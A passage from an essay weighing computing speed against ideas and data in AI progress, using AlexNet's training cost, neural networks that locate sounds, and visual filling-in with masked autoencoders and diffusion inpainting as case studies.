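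He also noticed that the methods changed as the machines got faster. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were finely hand-crafted because there was no computing power to waste. Around 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition went the same way. In 1992, a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that had learned from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. If this history is right, learning from examples became the better method partly because computers had become fast enough to do it.

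The economist Robin Hanson raised a good objection in the commentary on the paper. The successes Moravec cited came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the limit there, and had chosen fields where they thought programs lacked knowledge. Progress that followed computer speed in the first group of fields is weak evidence about the second. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious, and needs both trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He conceded a good deal with this answer, since a faster processor doesn't supply the knowledge.

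Hanson also asked why, if speed decides progress, most AI researchers shouldn't be fired and their salaries spent on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, because discoveries depend partly on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". So even Moravec thought that progress needed both fast machines and many people trying out ideas on them.

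### AlexNet and the cost of training

Learned systems add a further complication because a network needs training before it can run. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the best-known case, AlexNet. It won that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. The competition counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet was wrong on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

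The network combined three things that had not been available together before. The first was labelled data. ImageNet held over 15 million photographs from the web, which people had labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The competition used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. Most earlier collections held only tens of thousands of pictures.

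The second was a pair of graphics chips made for video games, which trained the network in five to six days. The third was a design from the 1980s, the convolutional network. In its early layers, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and the network reuses the same weights across the whole picture, so it can detect a pattern anywhere after learning it in one corner. This greatly reduces the number of weights that training has to set.

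The Toronto researchers added improvements of their own. Units that replace negative totals with zero learned several times faster than the older kind. Training on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs kept the network from merely memorising them. Another trick, called dropout, switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, for the same purpose. Most of the smaller changes reduced the error by about one percentage point or less. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected further progress to come "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". (GPUs are graphics chips.)

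AlexNet's published layer sizes are enough to estimate how long a 1970s computer would have taken to run it. The second layer, for example, has 186,624 units, and each multiplies 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 inputs by weights, for a total of about 224 million multiplications. All eight layers need about 720 million multiplications and nearly as many additions, so labelling one photograph takes about 1.45 billion operations, or 24 minutes at a million operations per second. The 60 million weights would have filled a PDP-10's memory about 200 times over, but the machine could have read them from disk in about five minutes at the transfer rate Moravec gives. So a PDP-10 with the trained network could have labelled a photograph in about half an hour.

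Training is another matter. For each photograph, the computer has to run the network and then work out how to change every weight, which together takes about three times as many operations as running it. AlexNet went through the 1.2 million photographs 90 times, according to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. The total is

3 × 1.45 billion × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations

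At a million operations per second, the speed of a PDP-10, that would take about 15,000 years. The two graphics chips finished in under a week, so they must have averaged about a trillion operations per second, a million times the PDP-10's speed. Moravec had estimated a shortfall of the same size in 1976. The match is partly luck, because he was estimating the computing power needed to run a brain, and AlexNet only labels photographs.

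The slow-run test is misleading for learned systems if we apply it only to the finished program. AlexNet passes it on a PDP-10, which seems to prove McCarthy right that the machines of the 1970s were fast enough. But a programmer would have needed to know the values of 60 million weights, and the only known way to find suitable values is to train a network. Given unlimited time and a million labelled photographs, a PDP-10 could do the training too, but no scientist can leave a computer running for 15,000 years. The same problem arises for robots that learn to walk in simulation, because a policy that runs on a small computer may take an enormous amount of practice to learn.

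On vision, McCarthy was right that ideas were missing, because no vision program of 1976 would have worked however long it ran. But Moravec was also right about computing power. Even with the right idea and the right data, a researcher in 1976 could not have trained AlexNet, and so could not have found out how good the idea was. Labelled photographs were missing too, which neither of them mentioned in the exchange.

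### Dividing the credit

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helped in the short run and pleased the researchers. In the long run, he wrote, general methods that improve with more compute, mainly search and learning, did better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. The lesson is bitter because it means much clever work on edges, shapes and grammar was wasted.

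Sutton's claim is about which ideas to choose, though some people read it as saying that only compute matters. Search and learning are themselves ideas, and they improve with more compute, while many other methods don't. AlexNet fits the lesson only in part. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem of recognising objects, so the network needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for missing data. They supplied it through the convolutional design, which assumes that nearby points belong together and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. The network learned the patterns themselves through training.

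Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, tried to measure the contribution of better methods separately. They asked how much compute the best method available each year needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Between 2012 and 2019 the amount fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, the usual trend in chips made computation about 11 times cheaper. The most efficient network in 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, and half as many operations per pass.

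The table applies this improvement to the two machines. The trillion-operation speed is roughly what the 2012 graphics chips achieved.

| Task | Operations | At a million per second | At a trillion per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label one photograph with AlexNet | 1.45 × 10^9 | 24 minutes | 0.0015 seconds |
| Train AlexNet | 4.7 × 10^17 | 15,000 years | 5.4 days |
| Reach the same accuracy with the best method of 2019 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 340 years | 3 hours |

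Seven years of better ideas greatly reduce the computation needed for training, but it is still too much for a PDP-10. Someone may yet find a method that a PDP-10 could handle. Until then, McCarthy's claim that the old machines were fast enough is true of running a vision program but unproven for producing one.

The factor of 44 is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also found that a small change in how fast the weights adjust during training often altered their results by a factor of two to four. Part of the gain came from using computers to search for good network designs, so the better methods were themselves partly a result of computing power.

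Measuring progress against a fixed target also leaves out what no earlier system could do with any amount of compute, and Hernandez and Brown thought these new abilities were probably the larger part of progress. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, far more than chips improved. Hernandez and Brown estimated that better methods made this equivalent to a 7.5-million-fold increase, a further factor of about 25. Most of the growth in these runs came from using more and better chips for longer.

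Estimates for language models, such as the threefold yearly saving that Forethought cites, give methods a larger share. One estimate put the total gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Neil Thompson and colleagues later trained small models with and without some of the main innovations of the period, but could account for less than a tenfold gain.

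Much of the difference came from a single change, replacing an older kind of network for text with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The two have different scaling laws, and the transformer's advantage grows with compute. On a small computer the gap is modest, so a researcher with a slow machine could have tested the transformer and seen little reason to prefer it.

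## Working out where a sound comes from

Locating a sound takes far less calculation than recognising an object in a photograph. The main step is to compare the signals at the two ears, which a PDP-10 could have done at about a fifth of real-time speed. Yet according to MIT News' *Where did that sound come from?*, models of human hearing long worked only in idealised settings, without the noise and echoes of real surroundings. A lack of speed is therefore a less likely explanation for the difficulty here than it was for vision.

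### Three cues to direction

In the eye, light from different directions falls on different parts of the retina. The inner ear sorts sound by frequency instead, so the brain has to work out direction indirectly.

One cue is arrival time, because a sound from the right reaches the right ear first. Suppose a distant source is at an angle θ from straight ahead, and treat the head as a ball of radius r. Measured from the centre of the head, the near ear is closer to the source by r sin θ. To reach the far ear, the sound has to bend around the head for a further distance rθ. Dividing the total by the speed of sound, c, gives a formula named after the psychologist Robert Woodworth:

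delay = (r/c)(θ + sin θ)

The angle is in radians, and c is about 343 metres per second. For a head with a radius of 8.75 cm, the delay is about 656 microseconds (millionths of a second) at 90 degrees and about 9 microseconds at 1 degree. People can notice a shift of about one degree straight ahead, although a single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, over a hundred times longer than the 9-microsecond delay. They can do this because the impulses are timed very precisely. Each ear has thousands of auditory nerve fibres, which tend to fire at the same point in each cycle of the sound wave (phase locking).

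The formula also correctly predicts that people locate sounds less accurately as the source moves to the side. Near 90 degrees, moving the source by one degree changes the delay by only about 4.5 microseconds, half as much as straight ahead.

Another cue is loudness, because the head blocks some of the sound on its way to the far ear. This works best at high frequencies. A 500-hertz tone has a wavelength of about 69 cm and bends around the head easily, while a 5,000-hertz tone has a wavelength of about 7 cm and is noticeably quieter at the far ear. Timing is less useful for high tones because they repeat quickly. A 3,000-hertz tone repeats every 333 microseconds, so a delay of 400 microseconds looks the same as one of 67. People rely mostly on timing at low frequencies and on loudness at high ones.

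Neither cue helps much in judging how high up a sound is. People judge that using the outer ear, whose folds strengthen some frequencies and weaken others in a pattern that depends on the sound's direction. Ears differ in shape, so each person has to learn their own patterns.

### Comparing the two signals

A program can estimate the delay by shifting one ear's signal against the other and looking for the best match. For each shift, it multiplies the two signals point by point and adds up the products. The shift with the largest total is its estimate of the delay.

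At 44,100 measurements per second, the rate used for music CDs, 20 milliseconds of sound gives 882 measurements per ear. The longest natural delay, 656 microseconds, is about 29 measurements. The program therefore tries 29 shifts in each direction and no shift, or 59 in all:

59 × 882 ≈ 52,000 multiplications

Doing this fifty times a second takes 2.6 million multiplications and about as many additions for each second of sound. A PDP-10, at a million operations per second, would need about five seconds to do them. It could have done the calculation on a recording, so this step passes the slow-run test. Desktop computers of the early 1990s were probably fast enough to do it live.

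In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve cells might make the same comparison using a row of cells, each of which receives one fibre from each ear and fires most when impulses from both arrive together. Along the row, the fibres from the left ear get longer and those from the right ear get shorter. If a sound reaches the left ear 300 microseconds early, the impulses arrive together only at the cell whose left fibre takes 300 microseconds longer to carry them than its right fibre. The position of the most active cell therefore gives the sound's direction. Each cell tests one delay, so a row of 59 cells would do the program's whole search at once.

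Barn owls, which can catch prey in complete darkness, have something very close to this. Singheiser, Gutfreund and Wagner (2012) review the evidence in *The representation of sound localization cues in the barn owl's inferior colliculus*. Nerve fibres in the owl's brainstem act as delay lines and connect to rows of cells that detect when impulses coincide. Cells further along each respond only to sounds from one small region of space, and together they form a map of the owl's surroundings.

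A tone repeats, so the owl's brain also has to pick out the true delay from several that fit. Cells at an intermediate stage respond equally well to delays one cycle apart. Cells in the map take input from a wider range of frequencies, which favours the true delay. For example, a 3,000-hertz tone might fit a delay of 67 or 400 microseconds, and a 3,500-hertz tone might fit 114 or 400, so only 400 fits both. This is one reason a rustle, which contains many frequencies, is easier to locate than a pure whistle.

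Mammals seem to locate sounds differently. *Population rate-coding predicts correctly that human sound localization depends on sound intensity* (Ihlefeld, Alamatsaz and Shapley, 2019) reports that nobody has found in mammals the cells that Jeffress's model requires, each of which stands for one direction. In his model, the cells also need only signals that excite them, but in gerbils, precisely timed signals that inhibit the cells play a crucial part. The mammalian brain may instead compare the overall activity of two large groups of cells, one tuned to the left and the other to the right.

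Ihlefeld and colleagues used quiet sounds to test between the two theories. If direction depends on which cell is most active, a very quiet sound should seem to come from the same place as a loud one, though listeners may be less sure of it. If it depends on how active each group is, the quiet sound should seem closer to the middle, because both groups respond weakly. Ten listeners judged low-pitched noises over headphones, and the quieter noises did seem closer to the middle. This result follows from the second theory only if the brain subtracts one group's activity from the other's, since a ratio would be less likely to shift with loudness. So I think the listening test supports the evidence from anatomy but isn't proof by itself.

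The argument about speed depends little on which theory correctly describes how people locate sounds. Engineers have used versions of Jeffress's model successfully in many applications, so anyone with two microphones and a modest computer could have used the basic method.

### Why the best match can be wrong

Two ears often receive signals that fit several different scenes. This makes locating a sound an underdetermined problem, so solving it takes prior knowledge of the world. Vision has the same difficulty.

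A source 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead gives the same delay between the ears as one 30 degrees to the right of straight behind. Raising or lowering the source can also leave the delay unchanged, so each delay fits a cone of directions. People often confuse front and back when they cannot move their heads. Turning the head helps because the delay grows for a source in front and shrinks for one behind, or the reverse, depending on which way the head turns.

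The outer ear's filtering can also separate these directions, but only if the listener has some idea of how the sound started out. At each frequency,

strength at the eardrum = strength at the source × effect of the ear

The listener receives only the product of the source's strength and the ear's effect on it. If the product is 12, the source might have had a strength of 6, which the ear doubled, or 4, which the ear tripled. A sound that lacks high frequencies may come from a direction where the ear weakens them, or it may have been dull to begin with. Knowing what voices and footsteps usually sound like makes some answers much more likely than others.

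Echoes add false directions. *The precedence effect in spatial hearing manifests in cortical neural population responses* compares walls to mirrors, since each one creates a second, reflected source. Suppose a speaker and a listener are two metres apart and both stand 1.5 metres from a wall. The reflected voice travels about 1.6 metres further and arrives less than five milliseconds after the direct one. A program that compares 20 milliseconds of sound at a time will mix the two, and with reflections from the other walls and the floor, the best-matching direction may not be the speaker's.

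People deal with echoes partly through the precedence effect, which means relying on the first few milliseconds of a new sound. In a typical experiment, two loudspeakers in different places each play a click. If the clicks are simultaneous, listeners hear one click from somewhere in between. If one is slightly later, they still hear one click, but from the loudspeaker that played first. If the gap is longer, they hear two clicks. *Noises on* explains that relying on the start of a sound makes localisation more accurate in rooms with echoes, because the direct sound always has the shortest path and so arrives first.

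A programmer could write a rule that gives more weight to the start of each sound. But in a busy kitchen, some sounds start and stop while others continue, so the program first has to work out which changes belong to a new sound. And when two people talk at once, the average of their directions may point to the empty space between them. Jeffress's model also doesn't cover elevation, and *Spike-Timing-Based Computation in Sound Localization* adds that the model is hard to build from realistic nerve cells, because differences in loudness also shift the timing of the cells' impulses.

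### Learning to hear with different ears

People can learn new relations between sound and direction as adults. *The plastic ear and perceptual relearning in auditory spatial perception* describes an experiment by Hofman and colleagues from the late 1990s, in which four people wore small moulds in their outer ears all the time. At first they became much worse at judging how high up a sound came from. Over the next 19 to 39 days they improved significantly. When the moulds came out, the four people did as well as before the experiment, so learning the new relations had not erased the old ones.

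Bremen, van der Willigen and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Learning in Human Sound Localization With Asymmetric Ears*, found that people learned to locate sounds only slowly and partially with moulds that made their two ears differ.

To learn like this, a listener needs a way to find out where sounds really came from. Sight and movement can often provide it, but may not be essential at the start. *Learning spatial hearing via innate mechanisms* describes a simulation in which a small built-in circuit can distinguish only left from right, and not very reliably. Its rough outputs train a larger network that estimates the actual angle. This makes it plausible that a brain could begin learning without labelled examples, though it does not show that babies learn this way.

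### Networks trained in simulated rooms

A neural network usually needs a very large number of labelled examples to learn to locate sounds. Recording them would mean moving a loudspeaker to thousands of positions in many rooms. Francl and McDermott instead generated them by computer for *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted* (2020, final version 2022).

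The researchers started with 385 short recordings, including voices, animals, machines and running water. A program placed each sound in one of five simulated rooms, calculated its reflections from the walls, and added background noise from several other places. It then adjusted the result to match what would reach the ears of a standard acoustic mannequin, including the effects of its head, torso and outer ears. A model of the inner ear split this into 36 frequency bands before it reached the network. The network had to pick the sound's direction from 504 options. The correct answers were known without extra work because each sound's position was set in the simulation.

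Because standard network designs were made for pictures, the researchers tried 1,500 designs on a supercomputer and kept the ten best. On simulated sounds outside the training set, the ten were off by an average of 4.4 degrees horizontally and 5.3 degrees vertically, ignoring front-back confusions.

The researchers ran a better test in a real conference room. They put the mannequin on a chair, with microphones in its ears, and played sounds from different directions. The networks had trained only in simulation, but they located these sounds about as accurately as people had located sounds in an earlier experiment. The comparison is not exact, because those people were in a quiet space without echoes. The networks' most common mistake was confusing front and back, which people also do when they can't turn their heads.

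The networks also did better than several standard methods that use two microphones. To see how much the ears mattered, Francl and McDermott trained the same designs on simulated input from two bare microphones, as far apart as the ears had been but with no head or outer ears. These networks did worse. Some of the information needed to locate a sound comes from the shape of the listener's body, and no calculation on the bare microphones' signals can fully replace it.

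Nobody trained the networks to imitate people, but they behaved like people in many classic experiments, for example by showing the precedence effect. When they received sounds filtered through 45 other people's ears, they generally became much worse at judging height, while their horizontal judgements hardly changed, much like those of the people with moulds. MIT News adds that both people and the model could locate only about three sources at once.

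The researchers then changed the simulated world and trained the networks again:

| Change to the training sounds | Clearest change in the network's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| No echoes | The precedence effect disappeared |
| No background noise | Adding more frequencies to a sound no longer affected accuracy as it does in people |
| Narrow bands of noise instead of natural sounds | Judgements of height no longer depended on the ears in the human way |

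All three kinds of network also did substantially worse in the real conference room. This experiment is the most useful for our question because the networks trained without echoes or noise had the same designs, learning method and number of training steps as the original ones, and differed in their training data. Training without echoes did not reward a network for relying on the start of a sound, and more speed would not have changed that.

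### Does more precise timing help?

In *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) tested which hearing tasks depend on precisely timed nerve impulses. They simulated 32,000 nerve fibres per ear and trained networks with the timing blurred by different amounts. The impulses kept time with sound waves up to about 3,000 hertz in the sharpest version, and up to 1,000, 320 or 50 hertz in the others.

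Going from the sharpest timing to the most blurred increased the average error by 6.4 degrees, but almost all of that increase came below 1,000 hertz. Timing above that made no difference to locating natural sounds in noise, though it did matter in an artificial test with pure tones. In that test, the 3,000-hertz networks could detect changes in delay of about 20 microseconds even at 2,500 hertz, whereas people lose this ability entirely by about 1,500 hertz.

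In one of the study's experiments, eleven people listened to natural sounds from 95 loudspeakers while noise played from nine of the other positions. The networks with sharp timing were nearly as good as people in most conditions, but people beat every network in the heaviest noise. Saddler and McDermott think the networks sometimes gave the location of the noise. If they are right, the networks measured a direction well enough but picked the wrong sound. Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) have since studied selection in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening*, training a network to recognise the words of one chosen speaker from signals at two ears.

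### Current systems and their limits

Outside the laboratory, a useful system must identify and locate each sound, often while several are playing. DCASE, a yearly sound-recognition competition, has a task for this. Shimada and Politis (2025), in *Stereo Sound Event Localization and Detection with Onscreen/offscreen Classification*, describe the 2025 version, which used ordinary two-channel sound. Because two-channel sound leaves many directions ambiguous, the organisers asked only for distance and the angle from left to right.

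*ToS* (2026) uses three networks for this task, each specialising in a different combination of what, where and when, because single networks often handle all three poorly. Wizwand's *Sound Event Localization and Detection on DCASE Task 3 Stereo SELD 2025*, a list of published scores, gives the average error in direction as 16.7 degrees for *ToS* and 23.8 for the organisers' system. Both systems also used video. These errors are much larger than the 4.4 degrees in Francl and McDermott's simulated rooms, but the recordings came from real scenes with overlapping sounds and lacked the filtering of a human ear.

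The 2026 task was harder still. Systems received sound from four microphones and had to outline each source on a map of all directions and name it as one of 13 types, according to DCASE's *Semantic Acoustic Imaging for Sound Event Localization and Detection from Spatial Audio*. The organisers made the correct maps with 32 microphones and supplied about 7.5 hours of recordings for development. In DCASE's published results, the best sound-only system scored 0.108 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It scored about 0.27 when a loose match with the correct outline was enough, and almost zero when the match had to be close.

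These low scores are weak evidence that machines can't tell where sounds come from, because a system that gets the direction right still loses the point if it names the sound wrongly or draws a poor outline. A team from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology found that the organisers' system mapped the sound energy reasonably well and failed mainly because its confidence scores were badly set. People would probably also do badly at drawing such maps by ear.

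Language models that accept sound have a different weakness. The November 2026 paper *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* describes SpheraAudio, a model that answers questions about the positions of sounds. SpheraAudio scored 74.57% on 5,852 questions about spatial properties, but only 30% on 120 questions that required it to reason about several observations together.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 33 of those 120 right and scored 56.49% on the larger set, although it received only one channel of sound and so had no differences between channels to compare. Some of the questions must therefore be answerable from other clues, such as what the sound is or how far away it seems. A high score on a test like this does not always show that a model can tell which direction a sound comes from.

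Simulation remains the usual way to get enough labelled examples. For *The World is Not Mono* (2026), researchers placed recordings in simulated box-shaped rooms and took the correct positions from the simulator, as Francl and McDermott had done. They also tested the model in simulated rooms, and some recordings could appear in both training and test. The results therefore show whether the model can handle new arrangements of sounds, but are weaker evidence of how it would perform in real rooms.

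### The missing ingredient

Machines for locating sounds mainly lacked knowledge of how ordinary sounds, rooms and ears affect the signals, which learned systems got from labelled examples. In 1948, Jeffress described a way to compare the signals from two ears, and raw speed was not the obstacle to doing so. Systems with two bare microphones also lacked suitable ears, though engineers could partly compensate by adding more microphones.

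Computing power still mattered, because producing the examples and training the networks required it. Francl and McDermott needed about 1,000 processor cores for four days just to calculate how sound travels through their simulated rooms. Their search through 1,500 network designs used about two years of graphics-chip time, or 12 hours per design. The final training was nearly seven times as long, so training one network took roughly 80 hours. At a trillion operations per second, about what AlexNet's two chips achieved, that is 2.9 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a PDP-10 about 9,000 years.

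So step 3 of the argument is right about this skill if "something besides speed" means knowledge of the world. But a researcher in the 1970s who thought of training a network on simulated rooms could not have done it. Nobody knows whether a person could have written equally good rules by hand.

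## Filling in what the eye does not receive

When a cat sits behind a picket fence, no light reaches the eye from the parts the planks cover. A person or program that completes the cat must get the missing information from somewhere else, and the laws of physics don't determine the colour of the hidden fur. Psychologists use "filling in" for this ability and several others. Some of these need very little computation, so we have to distinguish them before we can use the example to draw conclusions about speed.

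### Blind spots, Kanizsa figures and hidden objects

Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, because there are no light-sensitive cells there. It is about six degrees across, so at two metres it covers a circle about 21 cm wide, roughly the size of a face. The other eye normally makes up for the gap, but even with one eye closed people don't notice a hole. *Perceptual filling in of artificially induced scotomas in human vision* (Ramachandran and Gregory, 1991) repeats a story that King Charles II used his blind spot to make his courtiers' heads disappear. (A scotoma is a blind area.) With one eye closed and his gaze a little to the side, he would have seen the wall continue where the head was.

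The Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa devised a figure in which people see edges that are not on the paper. Three black discs, each with a wedge missing, stand at the corners of a triangle with the wedges facing inwards. People see a sharp-sided white triangle lying on top of the discs, slightly brighter than its surroundings, although the paper is equally bright everywhere. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998) reviewed the research on such effects in *Finding out about filling-in*. They point out that some figures produce clear edges without brightening and others do the reverse, so the brain probably produces the two effects in different ways.

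People looking at the cat see the pickets and have the impression that one animal continues behind them, though they see no fur in front of the pickets. This impression depends partly on seeing what is in the way. Pessoa and colleagues reproduce a drawing of four discs partly covered by rectangles. The discs are easy to recognise, but without the rectangles the same visible pieces look like odd fragments.

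### Does the brain fill anything in?

Seeing no hole doesn't prove that the brain has filled one in. The philosopher Dennett (1992) argued in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* that the phrase "filling in" confuses what a representation describes with how it is made. The sentence "the moon goes round the earth" describes continuous motion, but nothing in the sentence moves. A computer can likewise represent an area of 100 by 100 points as pink all over by storing 10,000 separate entries, or by storing an outline and the single label "pink".

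Dennett thought the brain mostly uses labels. His example is wallpaper with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. People see sharply enough to recognise a face only at the centre of their gaze, yet when they enter the room they see Marilyns all over the wall. On Dennett's account, the brain recognises one or a few, receives no evidence that the others differ, and labels the whole area "more Marilyns". The blind spot needs even less, because the brain has never received signals from there and has no process that depends on them. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, had suggested something similar, according to a TeachEngineering teaching text.

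Dennett explained gaps in time the same way. If a red spot flashes and then a green one flashes nearby, people see a single spot move across and change colour halfway. The brain can't have produced the green half of the journey before the green flash arrived. He argued that after the second flash, the brain concludes that one spot moved and changed colour, without producing any intermediate frames.

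In some illusions, colour seems to cover an area that contains only a few coloured lines. Dennett left it to experiment to determine whether the brain spreads the colour across the area or attaches one label to the whole area. He wrote that it would be impressive if somebody could show the colour spreading slowly.

Ramachandran and Gregory had published evidence of that kind the year before, though mainly for texture. They showed four people a grey square on a background of twinkling dots and asked them to keep looking at a point six degrees to one side. After five seconds on average, the square vanished and twinkling dots took its place. The dots often spread inwards from the edges over two or three seconds. When the experimenters switched to a plain grey screen, people saw a patch of twinkling where the square had been, for 2.4 seconds on average. It is hard to see what could have produced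 this patch if the brain had merely ignored the missing dots. Ramachandran and Gregory admitted that the dots around the square might have caused the patch by some kind of adaptation, but thought the same process would then probably explain the filling in too.

They also tested the natural blind spot. A thick red ring around it looked like a solid red disc, but when they added several thin rings further out, the blind spot seemed to contain rings. So the pattern people saw in the blind spot depended on more than the colour right next to it.

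Another of their experiments fits Dennett's view better. When the background was typed text, all four people saw text spread over the grey square, but none could read it. They saw something much closer to "more text" than to any particular letters.

Recordings from nerve cells in monkeys provide more direct evidence. Pessoa and colleagues describe a 1984 study by von der Heydt and others in which almost half the cells examined in one visual area responded to edges that were not in the picture, like those in Kanizsa's triangle. In a 1995 study by De Weerd and others, monkeys looked at a texture with a hole in it. At first, cells that covered the hole fired less than they did for an unbroken texture. Their activity rose to a similar level over a few seconds, about the time people took to report that the hole had disappeared. A third group found cells that responded when a long bar swept across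 the blind spot but hardly responded to a bar on only one side of it. Those monkeys were under anaesthetic, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about what an alert animal sees.

Pessoa and colleagues concluded that Dennett was right about the logic, since a person can see an even surface without an even pattern of activity in the brain. But they thought the evidence showed that activity does sometimes spread across the gap. In *Quasi-Modal Encounters Of The Third Kind* (1998), the psychologist Durgin offered other interpretations of two of their examples and argued that their use of brain cells to explain experience was naive. Pessoa and colleagues replied in *Filling-in is for finding out* (1998) that some kinds of completion come from activity laid out like a map of what the eye sees. I think the recordings are strong evidence of this for textures and edges, but much weaker evidence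 about the cat.

Whoever is right, this sort of completion takes little computation. In one experiment that Pessoa and colleagues cite, brightness spread at 110 to 150 degrees of visual angle per second. At that speed, it would cross ten degrees in less than a tenth of a second, or fewer than 20 of the five-millisecond steps that Feldman and Ballard allowed a neuron.

A program can do something similar by replacing each missing point with the average of its four neighbours and repeating this until the values settle. For a hole of 64 by 64 points, 4,000 rounds at five operations per point come to

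64 × 64 × 5 × 4,000 ≈ 82 million operations

A PDP-10 would need less than a minute and a half. Joining edges also takes little computation. If a picture has 1,000 loose ends of edges, there are about 500,000 pairs. Checking whether each pair lines up might take 20 operations, so checking them all would take ten seconds. But a program that joined every pair that lined up would also join the edge of a picket to a branch behind it. To reject such mistakes, the program needs some information about pickets and branches.

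### Many scenes, one picture

A picture fits many different scenes, so seeing is an underdetermined problem, like locating a sound. A toy car 22 cm long and one metre away covers as much of a photograph as a real car 4.4 metres long and 20 metres away. Brightness is ambiguous too, because

brightness in the picture = light falling on the surface × fraction that the surface reflects

White paper that reflects 90% of 100 units of light gives a camera the same reading as grey card that reflects 30% of 300 units, because both reflect 90 units. The camera gets no reading from the hidden parts of the cat.

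Helmholtz's answer in the 1860s was that seeing involves "unconscious inference". People see whatever would normally produce the signals that their eyes receive, and they draw on past experience to do this without noticing. The modern form of the idea is a rule of probability named after Thomas Bayes:

P(scene | picture) ∝ P(picture | scene) × P(scene)

The left side is the probability of a scene, given the picture. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(picture | scene), the likelihood, is the chance that the scene would produce this picture. P(scene), the prior, is how probable the scene was before anyone saw the picture.

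Suppose five strips of cat are visible through the fence. They could belong to one cat or be five loose cat-coloured pieces, one behind each gap. If each loose piece is equally likely to hang at any of 20 heights, the chance that the other four line up with the first is (1/20)^4, or 1 in 160,000. The strips of a real cat always line up. So even someone who thought loose pieces were as common as cats should favour the cat by 160,000 to 1.

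But the likelihood can't determine what is directly behind a picket, because a whole cat and a cat with a slot through its body behind each picket would produce the same picture. Only the prior makes the whole cat more probable, because cats don't normally have slots through them.

Programmers therefore need a prior that covers cats, chairs, shadows and everything else that might be in a photograph, and nobody has managed to write one by hand.

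### Learning from photographs with pieces missing

A neural network can learn something like a prior if the training program hides parts of photographs and makes the network predict them. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, did this at Facebook's AI laboratory with 75% of each picture missing. In a typical setup, the picture has 224 by 224 points, which the program divides into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 points. It hides 147 patches at random and leaves 49. One network, the encoder, processes only the visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the red, green and blue values of every missing point:

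147 patches × 16 × 16 points × 3 colours = 112,896 values

Nobody has to label anything, because the original photograph supplies the answers.

Each missing value normally has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^112,896 ways to complete the picture, a number with about 272,000 digits. All of them match the visible patches. In the slow-run test, a computer with unlimited time could list every completion and still have no basis for choosing the one with a cat in it. More speed would produce the list sooner, but the computer would still need a way to rank the pictures.

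Nearby colours would be enough to fill a small gap, but with three-quarters of the picture missing, the network has to use larger patterns, such as the usual positions of ears and legs. What it learns also helps it recognise objects. After further training with labels, the best of these networks classified 87.8% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, which He and colleagues report as a record among methods that used only ImageNet's standard training set. They also found that their design, which keeps hidden patches out of the encoder, made training at least three times as fast.

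The predictions tend to be blurry, and the reason is in the way training measures error. Suppose a hidden point is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If the network predicts g, the average squared error is

½g² + ½(1 − g)²

This is smallest when g is ½. The best prediction is a grey that is certain to be wrong.

### How diffusion models complete a picture

Diffusion models, a common kind of picture generator, produce a sharp answer instead of an average. In training, a program mixes a photograph with random noise:

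noisy picture = √a × photograph + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture has no noise when a is 1 and is all noise when a is 0. At a = 0.25, it contains the photograph at half strength and the noise at about 87%. The network receives the noisy picture and the value of a, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time.

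Completing a picture in this way is called inpainting. One common method works as follows:

1. The program starts with random noise over the whole picture.
2. The network estimates the noise, and the program removes some of it.
3. The program replaces the visible region with the real photograph, mixed with as much noise as the rest of the picture still contains.
4. It repeats the last two steps, often dozens or hundreds of times, until there is no noise left.

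The real photograph goes back in at every round, so the network estimates the hidden part using the real surroundings. If half a cat's face is visible, the estimates will tend towards a matching half.

A diffusion model produces different completions from different starting noise. In the black-or-white example, a perfect diffusion model would output black half the time and white half the time. Its output would look more realistic than grey, but it would be wrong half the time, with a squared error of 1. Its average squared error would therefore be 0.5, compared with 0.25 for grey.

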